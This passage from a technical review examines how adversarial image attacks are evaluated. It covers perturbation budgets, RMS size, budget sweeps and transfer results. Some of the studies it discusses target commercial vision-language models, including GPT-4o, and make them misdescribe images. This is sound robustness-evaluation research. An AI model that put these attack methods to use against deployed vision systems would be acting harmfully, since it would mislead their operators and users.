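They also submitted 400 altered images to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service whose model and training data they did not know. Clarifai gave labels unrelated to the true content to 57% of the targeted images made on VGG-16 and 76% of those made on four models. It returned a label close to the attacker's choice for 2% and 18% respectively. The researchers judged these matches themselves, because Clarifai uses different labels from ImageNet. The four-model images were also altered more, with an average RMS of 30.7 compared with 23.6 for the VGG-16 images. Larger changes could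 therefore explain part of the higher percentages, though the earlier result for a single surrogate at an RMS of 31 makes that less likely for the chosen labels.

### Success rates quoted without their sizes

Liu and colleagues did not claim that their images met a 16-level budget, and they noted that the four-model attack used smaller changes than the single-model one. Their success rate can mislead readers when it is repeated without the RMS. In the written version of his 2018 lecture, Goodfellow reprinted their four-model table, including its RMS column, but he discussed only the success rate, writing that images that fooled five substitute models had "a 100% chance" of fooling the target. The attack used four substitutes, and between 94% and 100% of the images fooled the target, depending on the model.

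A success rate can be misleading when it is reported without the size of the perturbations. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and VGG-16 as the target, Liu and colleagues' unlimited attack succeeded on 79% of images. For the same pair of model designs, Wang and colleagues later reported 36.5% for I-FGSM at a budget of 16. The unlimited attack also changed the images more, with an average RMS of 22.9, while no image from I-FGSM could exceed an RMS of 16. Reporting RMS with the success rates would not make the comparison exact, because the two studies used different photographs, but it would show readers that the attacks operated under different conditions.

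### Larger changes with lower success

More recent studies test bounded and unbounded attacks in the same experiment. In *AdvAD*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) tested PGD with an 8-level budget alongside four attacks that they class as unrestricted. Three of the four use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, and the fourth, NCF, alters colours. All the attacks had full access to the target model. The study reports L2 on the 0 to 1 scale for 224 by 224 colour images, so dividing by 388 and multiplying by 255 gives the RMS in levels.

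| Attack | RMS on ResNet-50 | Average largest change on ResNet-50 | Success on ResNet-50 | Success on ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8-level budget | 5.4 | 8 | 98.6% | 99.9% |
| DiffPGD | 7.5 | 63 | 92.1% | 76.9% |
| DiffAttack | 20.1 | 189 | 96.6% | 97.8% |
| ACA | 34.5 | 214 | 89.8% | 82.2% |
| NCF | 49.4 | 200 | 89.9% | 59.4% |

PGD made the smallest changes and succeeded most often. It also beat all four unrestricted attacks on the study's other two models. DiffPGD's average RMS of 7.5 levels is below 8, but its largest changes average 63 levels.

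Carlini and colleagues argue that unlimited attacks should always reach 100% success. If so, NCF's 59.4% on ConvNeXt is better evidence of a weak search than of a robust model. Li, He and colleagues likewise suggest that the optimisers behind these attacks may miss the best solution. The unrestricted attacks also aim to keep the picture natural-looking while changing its content, so they don't use their freedom purely to cause errors.

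This comparison covers only direct attacks. Li, He and colleagues left the unrestricted attacks out of their transfer tests because, they argue, transferability is comparable only when perturbation budgets are close. That is a sound reason not to rank them, but Liu and colleagues' results suggest that perturbation size matters most in transfer.

*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) did compare transfer, using commercial models that accept pictures and answer in text. Each attack tried to make the model describe the altered picture as if it were a different, chosen one. The stated budget was 16 levels, but the comparison included AdvDiffVLM, which *Efficient Generation of Targeted and Transferable Adversarial Examples for Vision-Language Models* (Guo, Pang and colleagues, 2024) had presented as unrestricted.

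AdvDiffVLM had a published normalised L2 of 0.095 on the 0 to 1 scale, or about 24 levels, so its images cannot all have met a 16-level budget. Its success rate on GPT-4o was nevertheless only 2%. M-Attack, which Li, Zhao and colleagues proposed, had a normalised L2 of 0.036, or about 9 levels, and succeeded on 95% of images. M-Attack repeatedly crops a random part of the picture and adjusts that part so that its internal features in three surrogate models resemble those of the chosen picture.

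This reading of the sizes depends on whether the study normalised by the number of pixels or the number of coordinates. Li, Zhao and colleagues write that they divided L2 by the square root of the "pixel number". If they meant pixels, AdvDiffVLM's RMS would be only about 14 levels, which would not show that it exceeded the budget. Results for SSA-CWA, another attack in the same study, are fairly good evidence that they meant coordinates. At budgets of 4, 8 and 16 levels, its normalised L2 values are 0.015, 0.030 and 0.060, or 3.8, 7.7 and 15.3 levels, and its normalised L1 values are almost identical. This is the pattern expected if the attack pushes nearly every coordinate to its limit and the study divides by the number of coordinates.

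AdvDiffVLM's low success is also specific to this test. Guo and colleagues had reported that it transferred better than several attacks run at a budget of 16/255. AdvDiffVLM's higher success rates in that comparison may well reflect a better method, but readers would need the actual sizes of the perturbations to rule out that larger changes contributed.

### When no limit gives a cleaner picture than a loose one

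Removing the budget can improve how the images look. *VIP* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack designed to protect privacy by hiding one object in a photograph from a vision-language model while leaving the rest of the scene recognisable. The attack reduces the image encoder's attention to the region containing the object. Its main form has no budget and clips only to the valid pixel range.

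The experiments tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs by asking each model whether the object was present, so a lower detection rate means a more successful attack. For two models, they also tested versions with L∞ budgets of 20 levels and 51 levels (0.2 on the 0 to 1 scale). They measured image quality with SSIM and with LPIPS, which compares images using a neural network's internal features and is lower for more similar images.

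| Model | Budget | Detection | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP2-T5 | 20 levels | 30.8% | 0.938 | 0.039 |
| BLIP2-T5 | 51 levels | 12.2% | 0.804 | 0.175 |
| BLIP2-T5 | none | 6.1% | 0.893 | 0.097 |
| InstructBLIP | 20 levels | 39.6% | 0.937 | 0.039 |
| InstructBLIP | 51 levels | 7.9% | 0.638 | 0.387 |
| InstructBLIP | none | 10.5% | 0.864 | 0.127 |

The version with no limit produced better-looking images than the 51-level version on both models. It hid the object more often on BLIP2-T5, though slightly less often on InstructBLIP. The 20-level version had the best image quality but left far more objects detectable.

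An attack with a 51-level budget can still produce a small perturbation, but the budget only sets a maximum, and nothing in this attack's objective rewards staying well below it. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues think that a loose budget can lead the search to poor solutions with visible changes in uniform areas. The stopping rule may also matter. The attack checks every 100 iterations whether the model still detects the object, and stops once it doesn't. If the search without a budget reaches that point sooner, it has fewer iterations in which to alter the rest of the picture.

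In the same study, Brachemi Meftah and colleagues also adapted PRM, an attack that disrupts the encoder's features, to the part of the picture containing the object. Detection was lower without PRM's usual limit, which is the more familiar result. It fell from 34.1% to 17.5% on InstructBLIP and from 19.6% to 14.3% on BLIP2-T5, while SSIM dropped from 0.987 to about 0.78 on both. The two versions of PRM also used different published settings, so the limit may not account for the whole difference.

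Because *VIP* reports neither RMS nor L2, it can't show whether the cleaner images had smaller perturbations or just better hidden ones. Telling these apart would require comparing attacks whose perturbations are actually the same size. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) does this by measuring the total size of each capped perturbation and limiting the uncapped attack to the same total on the same image.

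## How success changes as the budget grows

A success rate at one budget, ε, is a single point on a curve. To draw the rest of the curve, a researcher does a budget sweep, running the same attack on the same images at many values of ε and plotting the success rate against ε. The sweep helps separate the quality of the attack from the amount of change the budget allowed.

Suppose, in an invented example, that one paper reports a success rate of 70% for attack A and another reports 55% for attack B, on the same images and the same target model. A looks better, but the first paper used a budget of 16 levels and the second used 8. A full sweep gives these results:

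| Budget in levels | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A (invented) | 20% | 40% | 57% | 70% |
| Attack B (invented) | 32% | 55% | 72% | 84% |

B succeeds more often at every budget. A's apparent lead came entirely from its larger ε.

### Building and checking the curve

A minimum-distance attack gives the whole curve of success rate against budget in one run, while a bounded attack needs a separate run for each budget. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) save time by using binary search to find the smallest budget that fools the model on each image. This assumes that an image which fools the model at one budget will also do so at every larger one. The assumption holds for an ideal attack, because every perturbation within 8 levels is also within 16, but it sometimes fails for real attacks. Liu and colleagues saw this in 2016, when a growing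 one-step perturbation made a prediction switch between right and wrong.

For the same reason, if an attack's success rate falls as the budget grows, Carlini and colleagues take this as a sign that the attack is flawed. *SORA* (2026), a study of quick ways to make models resistant by training them on adversarial images, gives an example. One model, trained only on FGSM images, classified 38% of images correctly under an FGSM attack with a budget of 3 levels, 91% at 5 levels and 41% at 17 levels. Under PGD, a better attack, its accuracy was below 0.2% at all five budgets tested, so the 91% reflected a failure of FGSM rather than the model's resistance.

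Two defences' curves can also cross, so a ranking at one budget may not hold at another. In the same study, the training method FGSM-RS led another, MultiGrad, by 71.8% to 70.1% under PGD at 3 levels, but trailed it by 10.6% to 12.7% at 17 levels. Dong, Fu and colleagues found a similar reversal between TRADES and PGD-based adversarial training, with TRADES more accurate at about 13 levels and less accurate at about 38.

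*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) measured how far such reversals affect published rankings by changing the budget from the standard value used by RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, 17 defences moved at least five places under L2 budgets. On ImageNet, all ten models moved at least two places under L∞ budgets.

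### Why an unlimited attack should always succeed

At a budget of half the intensity scale, about 128 levels, an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey. The classifier has to give that grey picture a single label, which is right for only one class. In a test with ten equally common classes, its accuracy can't exceed 10%, however it was trained. Carlini and colleagues use this example to show that some published combinations of accuracy and distortion are impossible. They also give a limit for MNIST, where the median L2 distance from a digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9 on the 0 to 1 scale, or an RMS of about 82 levels, so any larger median distance reported for a defence must be wrong.

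With no limit, the attacker can replace the image with a real picture of another class, so success should reach 100% and only the size of the change distinguishes one attack from another. Carlini and colleagues suggest several ways to report that size. Suppose an unbounded attack fools a model on five images, and the largest pixel change in each is 3, 6, 9, 20 and 60 levels respectively (these numbers are also invented).

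- The median distance is 9 levels. The mean, which they also accept, is 19.6, because one image raises it.
- The success curve reaches 60% at 9 levels, 80% at 20 and 100% at 60. They advise extending the horizontal axis until the attack reaches 100%.
- With a stated threshold of 16 levels, the last two images count as failures and the success rate is 60%.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) counts an attack on an image as successful only if the model misclassifies the image and the perturbation is no larger than the threshold ε.

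The median distance is harder to define for transfer attacks, because some images may never fool the target model and so have no distance. Setting their distance to infinity keeps the median meaningful as long as more than half the images succeed. Averaging over only the successful images would leave out the hardest cases and make the attack look stronger than it is.

An unbounded run is still a useful check on a defence. If a defended model keeps 60% accuracy at a budget of 8 levels, it may be robust, or the attack may be too weak to find its errors. Removing the limit helps to tell these apart, because errors certainly exist in the full range of images. If accuracy then stays well above zero, the attack is failing to find them. A common cause is gradient masking, where a defence makes the gradient useless to the attacker without removing the errors.

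An attack could pass this test by reaching 100% at 200 levels and still miss many errors at 8. Failing the test, or nearly failing it, is more informative. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, a direct attack on a question-answering system with an ordinary image encoder succeeded on 35.0% of images at 4 levels and 39.6% at 16. This small rise on an undefended system suggests that the search or the scoring of answers was limiting the attack, which a run at much larger budgets could test.

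### The momentum sweep of 2017

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, ran an early sweep from 1 to 40 levels. Their attack, MI-FGSM, adds a memory to I-FGSM. At each step it combines the new gradient with a running total of the earlier ones,

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇L / (sum of the absolute values of ∇L)

and moves each coordinate according to the sign of g. With μ at 1, every past gradient keeps its full weight, so the perturbation changes direction less often. They made the images on Inception v3 and tested them on that model and on ResNet-152, using 1,000 photographs that all their models had classified correctly.

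In direct attacks on Inception v3, both iterative methods soon reached 100% success as the budget ε grew, and stayed there. One-step FGSM succeeded less often at large budgets, because a single long step relies on a gradient that is accurate only near the original image. When the attacks were transferred to ResNet-152, the success rates of all three rose roughly linearly with ε, and MI-FGSM's rose fastest.

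The sweep increased the number of steps along with the budget ε, because each step was one level long. But in a separate test with the budget fixed at 16, extra steps made I-FGSM transfer less well. The larger budget therefore explains the rise in success better than the additional steps do.

These models are now old, but later attacks show the same contrast between direct success and transfer.

### Four levels or sixteen

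The researchers behind *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* chose a budget of 4 levels for their main tests instead of the usual 16. They argue that an untargeted attack at 16 levels can succeed by spoiling the picture in a general way, without finding a weakness that the models share. To support the choice, they ran seven attacks at both budgets, with an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate and three other ordinary classifiers as targets. Four of the results are:

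| Attack | Direct success, 4 levels | Direct success, 16 levels | Average transfer, 4 levels | Average transfer, 16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100% | 100% | 2.8% | 6.2% |
| BFA | 99.8% | 100% | 6.9% | 51.4% |
| MEF | 100% | 100% | 8.6% | 49.4% |
| OPS | 96.4% | 99.8% | 14.3% | 71.9% |

The larger budget made little difference to direct success but increased transfer success fivefold for OPS, the strongest attack. BFA and MEF also swapped ranks, although the gap between them was small at both budgets.

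Transfer depends heavily on ε in these results, but that doesn't show that general spoiling was the cause, because a perturbation that exploits a real shared weakness would also do less damage at a quarter of the length. PGD rarely transferred despite having the same 16-level budget as the other attacks, so a large budget alone was not enough, though PGD's actual perturbations may have been smaller. Switching the surrogate to an adversarially trained Swin-B raised PGD's average transfer to the same three targets from 6.2% to 78.3%, a larger difference than the budget made for any attack in the table.

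The choice of 4 levels also affects one of the study's conclusions. Among four adversarially trained classifiers, plain PGD transferred on 5.8% of images at 4 levels and the more elaborate OPS on 5.9%. The researchers take this near-tie as a sign that the models' shared sensitivity matters more than clever attack design. At 16 levels, though, OPS had an advantage, averaging 48.5% compared with 37.2% for PGD.

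Their tests of purifiers, defences that clean a picture before passing it to a classifier, show what a large budget can hide. They made images by running PGD through one purifier and a ResNet-50 classifier, then tested the images on eight other purifiers, each paired with the same classifier.

| Defence | 4 levels | 8 levels | 16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContrastDiff | 58.0% | 97.0% | 100% |
| DiffPure | 63.6% | 97.8% | 100% |
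| JPEG compression | 82.2% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Gaussian filter | 96.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Average of all eight and no purifier | 80.4% | 98.8% | 100% |

At 4 levels, success ranged from 58.0% to 96.2% across the purifiers. At 16 levels it was 100% against all of them, so a test at that budget alone would have shown no difference between them.

Some of the errors may not come from the attack. The study was meant to use only images that every system classified correctly, but it lists accuracies of 87.0% to 97.8% for unattacked purified images. Such errors could add several points to the success rates at a budget of 4 levels, but they can't account for the rise at larger budgets.

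### A sweep that stayed nearly flat

By contrast, the medical-imaging study *Beyond Attack Success Rate* found that average success hardly changed when the budget increased sixteenfold, from 2/255 to 32/255. The study tested seven attacks on seven models, using skin, tissue, eye and chest images. Four of the models were convolutional networks, which build up their output from small patches of the picture, and three were vision transformers, which compare patches across the whole picture.

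| Models | Type of attack | Range of average success over the five budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | Direct | 93.1–94.1% |
| Convolutional networks | Transfer | 75.5–79.0% |
| Vision transformers | Direct | 99.5–100% |
| Vision transformers | Transfer | 91.4–92.8% |

The researchers conclude that success and perturbation size are largely independent. They also report a correlation of 0.03 between success and L2 over 3,500 combinations of dataset, model, attack and budget, but this adds little further evidence because it comes from the same flat results.

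The pattern is partly a ceiling effect, because direct attacks on the transformers already succeeded at least 99.5% of the time and a larger budget could hardly improve them. But transfer between the convolutional networks could have risen by more than 20 points and rose by only 3.5. A transfer rate of 75% at 2 levels is surprisingly high, given that PGD averaged 2.8% at 4 levels in the robust-defence study.

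A more likely explanation is that the study's success rate includes inputs that the model misclassified before the attack. The researchers took models trained on ImageNet's everyday objects and used them "without fine-tuning" on the medical images, so the models had no opportunity to learn the medical labels. If their answers were random, they would be wrong before any attack on 80% of images in the five-class eye dataset, 86% in the seven-class skin dataset and 89% in the nine-class tissue dataset.

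A high starting error rate can flatten a curve considerably. Let e be the share of images that the model gets wrong without an attack, and s the share of the remaining images that the attack turns wrong. If the first group stays wrong, then

counted success = e + (1 − e) · s

If e is 75% and the real success rate s rises from 2% to 16%, the counted rate rises only from 75.5% to 79.0%, which is the range in the table for transfer between convolutional networks. An eightfold increase in the real rate could therefore look almost flat in the counted rate. The 75% is an assumption, because the study does not report accuracy on unaltered images.

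The comparison between attacks also fits this explanation. Six of the seven attacks had average transfer rates between 80.5% and 81.4%, even though they included FGSM and MI-FGSM, which Dong, Liao and colleagues had found to differ widely. The seventh, the ensemble attack, reached 92.3%. It combined gradients from every surrogate in a model family, and those surrogates appear to have included the target, which would make it partly a direct attack.

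The way the study applied the budget is a less convincing explanation for the flat curve. The study rescaled its images to between −1 and 1, which is twice as wide as the usual 0 to 1 scale. If the software applied ε after this step, the budgets were 1 to 16 levels instead of 2 to 32. That is still a sixteenfold range, so the halving would not flatten the curve. The software also doesn't seem to have ignored ε, because PSNR and SSIM both got worse as the budget grew.

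Rerunning the attack with ε set to zero would test the counting explanation directly. If the models misclassify about three-quarters of the unaltered images, most of the reported success is ordinary error. Dong, Fu and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing the number of newly misclassified images by the number the model originally classified correctly. Without that correction, the medical study is weak evidence that perturbation size doesn't matter.

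### Scores that discount success by size

A full curve is awkward for ranking attacks, so some researchers combine success and size in one number. Liu, Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes*, give each successful image a reward that shrinks as its perturbation grows, and give failures nothing. The average over all images is

score = success rate × average reward of the successful images

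The reward is 1/ε, with ε in levels for L∞ attacks. The proposed method chooses a budget for each image, starting at 4 levels and raising the limit in equal steps up to 20. It stops once a separate group of models gives the true label a low enough probability. Compared with the same attack at a fixed budget, this raised transfer from 63.9% to 69.4% and the average reward from 0.115 to 0.136, so the score rose from 7.33% to 9.42%. The stopping threshold was tuned using results from the target model, which an attacker without access to that model could not do.

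The choice of discount can decide which attack wins. With a reward of 1/ε, doubling the budget has to double the success rate just to keep the score level. The purifier averages above show the effect when the 1/ε score stands beside one with a milder discount, a straight line that falls to zero at 32 levels:

| Budget in levels | Success rate | Score with reward 1/ε | Score with reward 1 − ε/32 |
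|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80.4% | 20.1% | 70.4% |
| 8 | 98.8% | 12.4% | 74.1% |
| 16 | 100% | 6.3% | 50.0% |

The best budget is 16 levels with no discount, 8 with the straight-line discount and 4 with 1/ε. The 1/ε reward strongly favours tiny changes. An attack that fooled only 10% of images with a change of one level would score 10%, more than an attack that fooled every image at 16 levels.

Rewards based on different measures of size can't be compared. Liu, Zhang and Zhang also tested attacks that alter a picture's style, where ε, up to 3.5, is the factor by which an attack may stretch certain internal features. One of these earned a reward of 31.3% with a success rate of 58.3%, while their best L∞ attack earned 10.7% with a success rate of 82.5%. Most of that gap in reward comes from dividing by a number near 2 instead of near 8.

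Scores based on the area under a success curve avoid choosing a single ε, but they still give less credit for larger perturbations. If the curve runs from 0 to a maximum budget E, an attack that first succeeds on an image at distance d earns credit over the remaining length, E − d. Dividing by E gives 1 − d/E, the same linear discount as in the table. Scionis and colleagues set E at the budget where the best combination of attacks has fooled the model on every image, so one unusually resistant image can raise E for all the others.

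Cinà, Pintor and colleagues warn that the area under an accuracy curve also depends on the model's accuracy before the attack. They therefore compare each attack with the best results that any tested attack achieved on the same model. The resulting score still depends as much on the implementation as on the attack method. The APGD attack, for example, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another.

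A 2021 competition for unrestricted attacks, which Liu, Zhang and Zhang won against 1,558 other teams, discounted successful attacks according to human judgement of image quality. Referees graded each image from 1 to 5, and a successful image scored its grade divided by 5. The lowest grade therefore still gave a fifth of the full score, whereas weighting by 1/ε gives a 20-level change a twentieth of the score of a one-level change. An image scored zero if the referees decided that its meaning had changed, so contestants could not score by turning a picture into a real example of another class.

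## Attacks with the same pixel budget but different RMS deviation

Budget sweeps describe an attack by its ε, but two attacks that stay within the same ε can have very different RMS deviations. A difference in their success rates may therefore come partly from the overall size of their perturbations.

Researchers can compare two attacks by holding the budget, the RMS or the success rate equal, and each choice answers a different question.

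| Held equal | Question answered |
|---|---|
| Budget | Which attack succeeds more often under the same limit on each coordinate? |
| RMS | Which attack succeeds more often with the same overall amount of change? |
| Success rate | Which attack needs the smaller or less visible change for the same result? |

An attack can win one of these comparisons and lose another.

### Why attacks use different shares of the budget

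At a budget of 16 levels, *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm* gives a typical RMS deviation of about 7 for PGD and about 12 for versions of PGD with momentum. One-step FGSM and the Square attack both come close to the maximum of 16. The Square attack needs no gradients; it changes square patches of the image by the full budget and checks the model's response each time.

Chen and colleagues attribute PGD's low RMS deviation to uneven gradients, which are very large at a few coordinates and small at most others. If an attack moves each coordinate in proportion to its gradient, a few reach the limit and the rest hardly change. FGSM avoids this imbalance by using only the sign of the gradient.

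Standard PGD also uses the sign of the gradient, but it takes many steps, and a coordinate can reverse direction between them. Over ten steps of 1.6 levels, a coordinate that rises seven times and falls three times ends 6.4 levels from its starting value. The RMS deviation would be about 1.6 × √10, or 5 levels, if every sign were chosen at random with equal probability, and 16 levels if no sign ever changed.

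Momentum reduces the number of reversals. Suppose, for illustration, that the gradient at one coordinate alternates between +3 and −1. Plain sign steps move the coordinate up and down by equal amounts, so after ten steps it is back where it began. Momentum adds up the gradients instead, giving running totals of 3, 2, 5, 4, 7, .... The total stays positive, so the coordinate rises at every step until it reaches the 16-level limit.

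The property that helps momentum find a consistent direction therefore also makes the perturbation larger. A higher success rate for a momentum attack at ε = 16 could come from either effect.

### Testing whether RMS explains success

Chen and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of perturbation size by attacking 1,000 ImageNet photographs with seven optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into steps. They used plain gradient descent, two forms of momentum, Adam, two methods related to Adam, and M-SVAG, which adjusts momentum steps for the variability of the gradient. They used VGG-16, ResNet-50, Inception v3 and DenseNet-121 as surrogate models. They measured the success rate as the average error rate of nine target models, three of them adversarially trained.

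They skipped photographs that the surrogate misclassified before the attack but kept those that only a target misclassified, so the targets' ordinary errors make the differences between optimisers look smaller.

In the first comparison, each attack ran until the surrogate's loss reached the same value. The Adam family had the highest RMS and transfer success, and the two momentum methods had the lowest. Attacks with higher RMS transferred better, with one exception: M-SVAG transferred better than plain gradient descent despite a smaller RMS. The pattern held for all four surrogates.

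Momentum's low RMS deviation here seems to contradict the typical values of 7 for PGD and 12 for its momentum versions. The stopping rule may explain the difference, because RMS deviation depends on when an attack stops as well as on the optimiser. If momentum reaches the required loss sooner, the attack ends before many coordinates have changed much, whereas an attack with a fixed number of steps keeps pushing them towards the limit.

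A correlation across seven optimisers can't show that size causes transfer, since a better optimiser might produce both. Chen and colleagues therefore increased the size directly by adding a reward for distance to the loss:

L′ = L + γ · ‖x′ − x‖₂

Here ‖x′ − x‖₂ is the L2 size of the perturbation, and γ > 0 sets the strength of the reward. Every attack again stopped at the same value of the original loss L. RMS deviation and transfer success both rose for every optimiser on every surrogate.

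This is the best evidence in the study that perturbation size matters within a fixed budget. The surrogate's loss was no higher with the larger perturbations, but the target models made more errors. The gradient of the added term at coordinate i is γ · δᵢ/‖δ‖₂, which has the same sign as δᵢ, so the term moves each coordinate further in the direction it has already moved. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of strengthening an existing adversarial pattern, but does not show that enlarging the perturbation in other ways would help.

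### What happens when RMS is fixed at 15

Chen and colleagues also tuned the attacks and stopped each one when its RMS approached 15 levels. For almost all of the seven optimisers, the attacks then transferred about equally well from a given surrogate. The researchers concluded that the choice of optimiser hardly matters once RMS is fixed.

An RMS of 15 is a poor place to test this, because it is so close to the limit of 16. The mean squared change is 225 and no squared change can exceed 256. By the reverse Markov inequality, the share of coordinates that moved by less than 8 levels is at most

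(256 − 225) / (256 − 64) = 16%

At least 84% of the coordinates must have moved by at least half the 16-level budget. With an RMS deviation of 10, up to 81% could have moved by 8 levels or less, leaving far more freedom in where to concentrate the changes.

Near the limit, attacks can still differ in which coordinates they raise and which they lower, and random noise shows how much these signs matter. But all seven optimisers used the same loss and surrogate, so their signs may have been similar. The result is equally consistent with size being decisive and with seven related methods converging on nearly the same perturbation once most coordinates reach the limit.

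Testing other types of attack at a moderate RMS would help distinguish between these explanations. A later benchmark includes such a comparison, although it had a different purpose.

### Twenty-three attacks at the same budget

*Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023; latest version published in a journal in 2026) compared 23 transfer attacks with plain PGD at a budget of 16 levels. The tests used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and 5,000 ImageNet photographs that four convolutional networks had all classified correctly. Each attack ran with only its core technique, even if its inventors had combined it with others.

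The table shows PGD and five of the attacks. DI randomly resizes and pads the picture before computing each gradient, and MI adds momentum. TAP and FIA disrupt the surrogate's internal features, and FIA concentrates on those that matter most to the label. CDA trains a separate network to generate perturbations. The RMS values are converted from the average PSNR, so they are approximate.

| Attack | RMS in levels | LPIPS | Success on DenseNet-121 | Success on Inception v3 | Success on ViT |
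|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 10.0 | 0.175 | 79.6% | 43.6% | 21.2% |
| DI | 10.2 | 0.176 | 99.0% | 69.8% | 36.9% |
| FIA | 12.0 | 0.225 | 97.5% | 88.4% | 61.8% |
| TAP | 13.2 | 0.314 | 77.0% | 50.3% | 28.0% |
| MI | 14.6 | 0.290 | 85.7% | 55.8% | 31.4% |
| CDA | 15.7 | 0.337 | 99.2% | 97.8% | 82.1% |

DI and PGD make changes of almost the same size, but DI succeeds 26 percentage points more often on Inception v3. MI makes changes over 40% larger than DI's but transfers less well to all three models. The size of the changes therefore can't explain these differences, and this is much stronger evidence than the near-tie at an RMS of 15.

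Perturbation size is somewhat related to success across the benchmark's 25 sets of results, which include PGD and two versions of one attack. The correlation between converted RMS and average success on the four undefended target models other than the surrogate is about 0.35, so RMS accounts for only about an eighth of the variation in success between attacks.

A defence can reverse the advantage of a larger perturbation. CDA has the highest RMS deviation of all the attacks, but it succeeded on only 3.9% of images against the purifier NRP, compared with 78.9% for PGD. Zhao and colleagues explain that NRP's training included smooth, large-scale patterns like those CDA produces, so it removes them well but removes PGD's finer patterns poorly.

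The benchmark also shows that attacks with the same pixel budget can use different amounts of computation. With Inception v3 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the target, VT, which averages gradients over several noisy copies of the picture, succeeded on 68.6% of images using 20 copies. DI succeeded on 65.4% with one copy and 76.5% with 20. Earlier papers had compared attacks that used different numbers of copies, so a newer method could look better because it used more computation, rather than because of its design or the size of its changes.

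### Transfer attacks that look worse than PGD

Zhao and colleagues were mainly interested in visibility, which they measured with PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS, ΔE and the Fréchet inception distance (FID). ΔE is a colour difference designed to match human vision. FID compares whole sets of images using the internal features of an Inception v3 classifier. Lower values of ΔE and FID mean more similar images.

PGD had the best score on every measure except SSIM, where both versions of the RFA attack did better. RFA uses an adversarially trained surrogate and produces smooth changes that leave the picture's structure largely intact. The researchers concluded that transfer attacks achieve greater success by making more visible changes, and that a single L∞ budget is not enough for a fair comparison. In their small viewer study, the attacks that used a generator network, such as CDA, also looked worst.

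The loss of image quality varies greatly between attacks. CDA's LPIPS is nearly twice PGD's, but DI's LPIPS is only 0.001 higher than PGD's, and its SSIM is only 0.001 lower. By these measures, DI succeeds more often than PGD with almost the same image quality.

FID, by contrast, rises from 33.8 for PGD to 66.1 for DI, but this increase may not reflect visible damage. FID depends on a classifier's features, and an attack that transfers well to Inception v3 is likely to disturb those features even if a person sees no added distortion. A high FID could therefore partly reflect the attack's success.

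The overall finding still holds for a test with a fixed limit of 16 levels, where the attacks that transfer best are often the ones that alter the picture most. It doesn't establish whether an attacker has to alter the picture that much to get good transfer.

### Comparing attacks at equal success

Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, argued that the conflict between transfer and invisibility comes from comparing attacks at one fixed budget. PGD's images look cleaner than those of stronger attacks at 16 levels, but PGD succeeded on only 32% of images in their tests. A stronger attack could reach 32% with a smaller budget. They argued that the fair comparison is between the images the two attacks produce at that success rate.

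Each attack was run at budgets from 2 to 32 levels, and its success rate and several measures of image quality were recorded at every budget. Quality was then plotted against success. A vertical line at, say, 50% success shows which attack produces the better-looking images at that success rate. The attacks' budgets don't have to match, because each attack uses whatever ε it needs.

To reach about 50% success, MI-FGSM needed a budget of 22 levels, while MDCSMEF needed 6. MDCSMEF averages gradients over points near the current image and can shorten the steps at individual coordinates as the attack proceeds. Stronger attacks also scored better than PGD on image quality measures when their success was lowered to PGD's 32%.

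The gap between 22 and 6 levels is wide enough to imply a difference in RMS deviation as well. An image within a 6-level budget can't have an RMS deviation above 6. MI-FGSM's average PSNR at a budget of 16 corresponds to an RMS deviation of about 11.5, and nothing suggests that this would fall by about half when the budget rises to 22.

The success rates in this study are averages over seven target models and the ResNet-50 surrogate, so they mix transfer with direct attack. If every image fooled the surrogate, an average of 50% over the eight models would mean 43% over the seven targets, and PGD's 32% would fall to 22%. Including the surrogate overstates transfer but has little effect on the comparison at equal success. If the two attacks had the same average success rate but their rates on the surrogate differed by 10 points, their average transfer rates would differ by only about 1.4 points.

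Zhao and colleagues' own results support the argument. They repeated their tests with a pixel budget of 8 levels, so stronger attacks at that budget can be compared with PGD at 16. In the table, GAPF is another attack that uses a generator network, and RFA is the version whose surrogate was trained against small L2 perturbations.

| Attack and budget | RMS in levels | LPIPS | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | Inception v3 | ViT |
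|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 16 levels | 10.0 | 0.175 | 79.6% | 72.7% | 43.6% | 21.2% |
| DI, 8 levels | 5.4 | 0.062 | 91.6% | 92.6% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| RFA, 8 levels | 6.4 | 0.086 | 92.9% | 86.8% | 73.1% | 41.6% |
| GAPF, 8 levels | 7.4 | 0.095 | 93.5% | 96.6% | 49.2% | 22.9% |

RFA and GAPF beat PGD on all four targets with smaller changes and lower LPIPS. DI does so on three and falls half a point short on the fourth. FID is again the exception, slightly worse for DI and RFA than for PGD and much worse for GAPF.

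Dai and colleagues found a similar pattern among attacks designed to be hard to see, this time with a vision transformer as the surrogate. At about 63% success, three such attacks had LPIPS values of 0.156, 0.162 and 0.320. OPS had the highest success rate of the seven attacks in their main test, at 96%. With a smaller budget, it matched the stealth attacks' 63% success with an LPIPS of 0.042. Reducing a strong attack's budget therefore worked better than using a method built for stealth.

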